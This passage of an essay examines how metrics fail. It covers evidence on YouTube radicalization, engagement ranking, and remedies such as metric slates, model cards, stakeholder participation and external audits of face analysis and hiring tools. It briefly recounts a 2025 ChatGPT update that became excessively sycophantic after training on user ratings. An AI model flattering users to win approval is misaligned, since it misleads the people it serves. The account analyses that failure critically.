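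Regulators and courts are now using the word "addiction". On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks EU law, because the more a user interacts with videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed shows. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In the United States, a Los Angeles jury decided in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. A judge let the verdict stand in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta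 And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and Meta has appealed. In August a federal appeals court allowed 2,400 similar suits to proceed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. These decisions show that a jury and a regulator can be persuaded that social media is addictive, but they don't settle the science. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the premise.

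### Do recommendations radicalize people?

The TikTok case concerns sadness and body image, but Thomas and Uminsky's leading example is political. They list recommendation algorithms "contributing to radicalization" among the most alarming failures of AI, citing *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues.

Ribeiro's team studied about 330,000 videos on roughly 350 channels, which they sorted into mainstream media and three political groups. From mildest to most extreme, these groups were the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "alt-lite" and the white-nationalist "alt-right". The researchers then followed individual users through more than 70 million comments. Many users who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on the milder channels, and the three groups' audiences increasingly overlapped.

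This is good evidence that some people moved toward extreme channels, but much weaker evidence that YouTube's algorithm moved them, because a comment doesn't show how the commenter found the video. They could have found it through a friend, a link on another site or one YouTuber's guest appearance on another's channel.

The researchers examined the algorithm separately by collecting about two million recommendations. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels, but alt-right content was reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. The researchers collected the data without personalization, so the results can't show what YouTube would have recommended to someone who regularly watched such material. Thomas and Uminsky's claim that short-term incentives led the algorithm to promote white supremacy goes further than this evidence.

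Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues later studied what people actually watched in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), using the browsing histories of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Few people watched far-right videos, and those who did often arrived from other websites or searches. The team found no sign that recommendations systematically led people to such videos, and viewers did not drift toward more extreme material during a session.

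Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined browsing data with a survey of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Viewing of extremist channels was heavily concentrated among a few people who already had high racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels, and rarely followed the recommendations they saw.

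In both studies, people chose their own videos, so the studies can't fully separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's taste. In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi's team used bots to separate the two. Each bot first watched the videos in a real user's history. Some bots then continued with what that user really watched next, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than those that followed the users' own choices, and the difference was largest for the histories of heavy partisan viewers.

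In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content. Chen's data and the bots came after that change, so they are limited as evidence about the period that worried Chaslot. YouTube may already have repaired the system by then, perhaps because of critics like him. But the browsing histories from 2016 to 2019 mostly predate the change, and they don't show the algorithm driving people toward the far right either.

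Experiments can also test whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions. Naijia Liu and colleagues published four such experiments in *PNAS* in 2025, with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave some people balanced recommendations and others recommendations that leaned heavily to one side. The slant had little effect on participants' views about policy. Radicalization may well be slow and rare, and the experiments could have missed it because the exposure was short and an average over thousands of people can hide a strong effect on a few. But a strong and general pull toward extremism should have shown up in at least one of the experiments.

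### What users say they want

None of this makes engagement a good measure of preference. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected tweets from the timeline that Twitter's algorithm had ranked by predicted engagement and from a list of the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked the users about each tweet.

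Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological list. Users reported that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They did not prefer those tweets to the political tweets in the chronological list, but they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across tweets of all kinds. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what these users wanted in general but a bad one for politics, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that how well engagement reflects what people want depends on the content.

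The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show that anyone's politics changed. It supports the claim that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim about radicalization.

Milli's team also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see, which is close to what the European Commission now asks of TikTok. Anger and hostility fell. But users tended to favor tweets from their own side, so the new ranking might also have shown them fewer of their opponents' views. Asking people what they want brings a platform closer to their preferences, but some of those preferences are part of the problem. The resentful viewers in Chen's study had chosen to subscribe to extremist channels and would probably have rated the videos highly.

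## The four remedies and how well they work

Milli's team replaced one metric with a better one when it ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Thomas and Uminsky propose four remedies that would change how organizations use metrics in general.

### A slate of metrics

A technology company may hire many people from underrepresented groups but treat them so badly that they soon leave. Thomas and Uminsky would therefore look at hiring alongside promotion rates, retention rates, share ownership and the number of harassment victims silenced by nondisclosure agreements, without combining these measures into one score.

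Thomas and Uminsky add that a slate of metrics is harder to game, quoting the management scholar Andrew Likierman, who made this claim in *Harvard Business Review* in 2009. Likierman's example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped using billable hours as its single metric and based bonuses on seven criteria instead: quality of work, client service, integrity, respect for colleagues and mentoring, support for diversity, contribution to the community, and contribution to the firm as a whole.

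The idea is that gaming one metric often damages another. A lawyer who works slowly to bill more hours would do worse on client service. But Thomas and Uminsky cite no evidence that gaming at the firm fell. Criteria such as integrity also require judgment, so any improvement may have come from the judgment rather than the number of criteria.

Manheim (2023) points out in *Building less-flawed metrics* that adding metrics doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. A school that adds science tests to its math tests is no better protected against cheating, and it loses more class time to testing.

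People also tend to combine a slate of metrics back into a single score. Clifford Chance still had to pay each lawyer one bonus, so somebody had to decide how much each criterion counted. Training a model raises the same problem, because it requires a rule for deciding whether each adjustment is an improvement. Because an adjustment can reduce one kind of error, L₁, but increase another, L₂, engineers usually minimize a weighted sum, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, which is a single metric. England's star ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets in this way, and managers still gamed them.

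Engineers can avoid a weighted sum by maximizing one metric while keeping the others above a minimum. Neth's two-feature example shows how much this can help, although the calculations here are not Neth's. Maximizing x (happiness) alone reduces y (beauty) to zero and yields a total of 4.25. If y has to be at least 3, x can rise only until 2^x = 12, or x ≈ 3.58, and the total is about 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. The minimum has to be roughly right, though. A minimum of 1 yields only 5.17, and a minimum of 4 yields 6.

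Now add a third feature, z, which people value just as much but nobody measures. The limit becomes

2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20, with x, y and z ≥ 0.

The best outcome has about 2.74 of each feature, for a total of 8.21. An optimizer that maximizes x + y will reduce z to zero and leave x and y at about 3.25 each, for a total of 6.50.

| What people value | What the optimizer does | Total value | Best possible |
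|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | maximizes x | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| x and y | maximizes x, with y at least 3 | 6.58 | 6.64 |
| x, y and z | maximizes x | 4.17 | 8.21 |
| x, y and z | maximizes x + y | 6.50 | 8.21 |

Measuring two features is much better than measuring one, but it does nothing for the third.

People can keep a slate of metrics as separate scores when they use it to compare finished models. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, recommend this for tests of fairness. One of their examples is image-captioning software. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the scene, but transgender and non-binary people may object to software guessing it. Averaging a score for correct guesses with a score for not guessing would hide this conflict. With separate scores,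 the people choosing a model can see the trade-off and decide which matters more for their purpose.

Manheim discusses several other ways to make metrics harder to game:

- **Secrecy.** People can't game a metric they don't know about, which is why schools keep exam questions secret. But people gradually work out what evaluators reward.
- **Choosing the metric afterwards.** Evaluators can discard any measure that people have gamed. They can also use this freedom to justify a decision they have already made, so Manheim suggests announcing the possible measures in advance.
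- **Randomization.** If chance determines how much each measure counts, gaming any one of them is less rewarding. However, two people who do equally valuable work may receive different rewards.

All three can seem unfair, and sometimes they are. A teacher who lost a job because of a secret or partly random formula would find it very hard to contest the decision.

Manheim also suggests setting a standard to meet instead of a number to maximize. Salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed target have less reason to alienate customers by chasing more sales. But Manheim accepts that a fixed goal does not necessarily remove the pressure to cheat. Wells Fargo's employees opened fake accounts to meet their sales targets.

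### Qualitative accounts

An organization can add something to its slate of metrics only after somebody notices that it matters. Thomas and Uminsky take a similar argument from Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of *The New York Times*. Wiggins wrote in 2018 that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, or which metrics will capture it. Data scientists should therefore work with user researchers, or learn their skills, so that users have a voice.

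Thomas and Uminsky also see model cards as a step in this direction. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these documents in 2019 to accompany machine-learning models. A card gives test results and describes the model's intended uses, the assumptions behind it, ethical concerns and other caveats. A hospital might learn from a card, for example, that nobody has tested the model on children.

However, the developer usually writes the card and can do so without talking to any users. The test results may also be less informative than they look. Wang and colleagues note that the card for Anthropic's Claude 3 reported results on social bias from multiple-choice questions, although a model's answers to such questions don't necessarily predict what it will write in ordinary text.

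An update to ChatGPT in spring 2025 is a better test of Wiggins's argument, because the metrics conflicted with some testers' impressions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users found it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI released the update because of the test results and the early users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

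The testers had noticed something that no metric covered, as Wiggins would expect. But people remember this case because the testers were right. Testers may often have vague doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI did not report how often that happens. The case is stronger evidence that qualitative accounts achieve little if they can't stop a release. OpenAI said it would in future let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy, which should catch the same fault next time but also give developers another metric to optimize.

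### The people a metric affects

Testers work for the developer or at its invitation, and may not notice what matters to other people. Thomas and Uminsky want domain experts and the people most affected by a metric to help choose it from the start. Thomas thinks most teachers could have predicted that judging them mainly by test scores would do harm.

Thomas and Uminsky point to the *Diverse Voices* method, which Meg Young, Lassana Magassa and Batya Friedman developed for writing technology policy. Policy writers show a draft to small panels of people from groups they might otherwise overlook, then revise it in response. Designers could do the same with a proposed metric.

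Thomas and Uminsky also draw on the writer Tom Slee, who argues that an algorithm stops working as designed once people follow the incentives it creates. It then needs outside rules, or guardrails, that limit how people may respond, such as a ban on fake reviews. Setting these rules involves value judgments, and the company that owns the algorithm may have financial reasons to judge badly. Slee suggests that journalists without Facebook's financial incentives would be better placed to handle the ethical problems of its News Feed. On this view, companies should share control over the rules rather than only ask for opinions.

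Mona Sloane and colleagues criticize participation that lacks such control in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization consults people to make a system look legitimate but keeps the decisions for itself. They also point out that users often contribute to machine learning without being paid or even knowing it, for instance when they label images to prove they are human.

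Open consultation can also favor people who already have influence. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) describes how New York City drafted a law on automated hiring tools. Civil society groups had campaigned for the law, but after rounds of public comment and heavy lobbying by large employers and software vendors, it covered fewer systems than first proposed.

Participation has sometimes changed a metric, however. David Robinson describes one case in *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the 2000s, the US organ transplant network considered ranking kidney patients largely by how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Critics, including patients, objected that this would disadvantage older people. The system that took effect in 2014 uses expected survival much less. It gives the patients expected to live longest priority for the best fifth of kidneys, but relies heavily on waiting time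 for the rest. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps patients whose doctors were slow to put them on the list.

That process took about ten years, and an organization choosing a metric for a minor product won't spend that long. The process also couldn't satisfy everyone, because a kidney that goes to an older patient can't go to a younger one. As with image captions, consulting people can reveal a conflict without resolving it.

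### External audits

Users and affected people often can't see how an algorithm treats others, but an auditor can test it on thousands of cases. Some of the best evidence that auditing works comes from face-analysis software. In a 2017 audit called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender. All three made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The researchers told the companies about the results, then published them with the companies' names.

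All three companies soon released new versions. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. There are no 2017 results for those two, so they may have been improving as well. But the size and speed of the three companies' improvements suggest that the audit contributed to them.

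The episode also shows why the auditor should be independent. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside researchers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only cases where its software was at least 99% confident.

An audit can become a target too. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested three companies' software on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. By then, auditors had publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender, but not Clarifai. For each task, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst results among four groups, defined by skin type and sex:

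| | Earlier public audit on gender? | Gap in identifying gender (points) | Gap in estimating age (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Raji and colleagues write that this "may imply" that companies fix only the tasks on which auditors have publicly tested them. Their caution is justified, because they tested three companies at one point in time and so couldn't tell whether the age gaps had grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Clarifai's smaller age gap is also unimpressive, since its software got ages right only 55% of the time. Still, the results are what one would expect if companies had worked on little beyond what the auditors measured.

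Raji and colleagues also question whether gender classification was the right task to improve. Software that sorts everyone into men and women can harm transgender and non-binary people even if it is equally accurate for every skin type, so auditing its accuracy isn't enough to decide whether anyone should use it.

New York's hiring law, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio.

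*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to their tools, so the low coverage doesn't prove widespread lawbreaking.

The published audits also had serious gaps. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. The ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if the tool rejected them all, and rise to 1.2 if it selected them all. Some audits used artificial test data instead of real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found scores that came from a random number generator. Such an audit can comply with the law without showing how the tool treats people.

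Groves interviewed auditors and other experts and concluded that the law had failed to make hiring fairer. It did produce a standard test, and auditors reported that some companies had adopted more responsible practices because of it. Part of the problem was that the law relied on publicity without making the results easy to find. Gender Shades also relied on publicity, but it compared named competitors and received wide press coverage.

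The largest AI developers are about to hire their own auditors. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Standards for the internal controls aren't due until January, so the companies may choose their auditors before they settle what the auditors will check.

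These auditors will assess a company's controls rather than test how its models behave, and they will depend on the company for their fees. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that policy proposals often favor audits that the audited company pays for and controls, and they argue for a larger role for outsiders. The Gender Shades researchers had no such ties. They used only the access any software developer could get, and the companies had no say over what they tested or published. An auditor working inside an AI company could examine much more, including unreleased models, but the company could decline to hire that auditor again.
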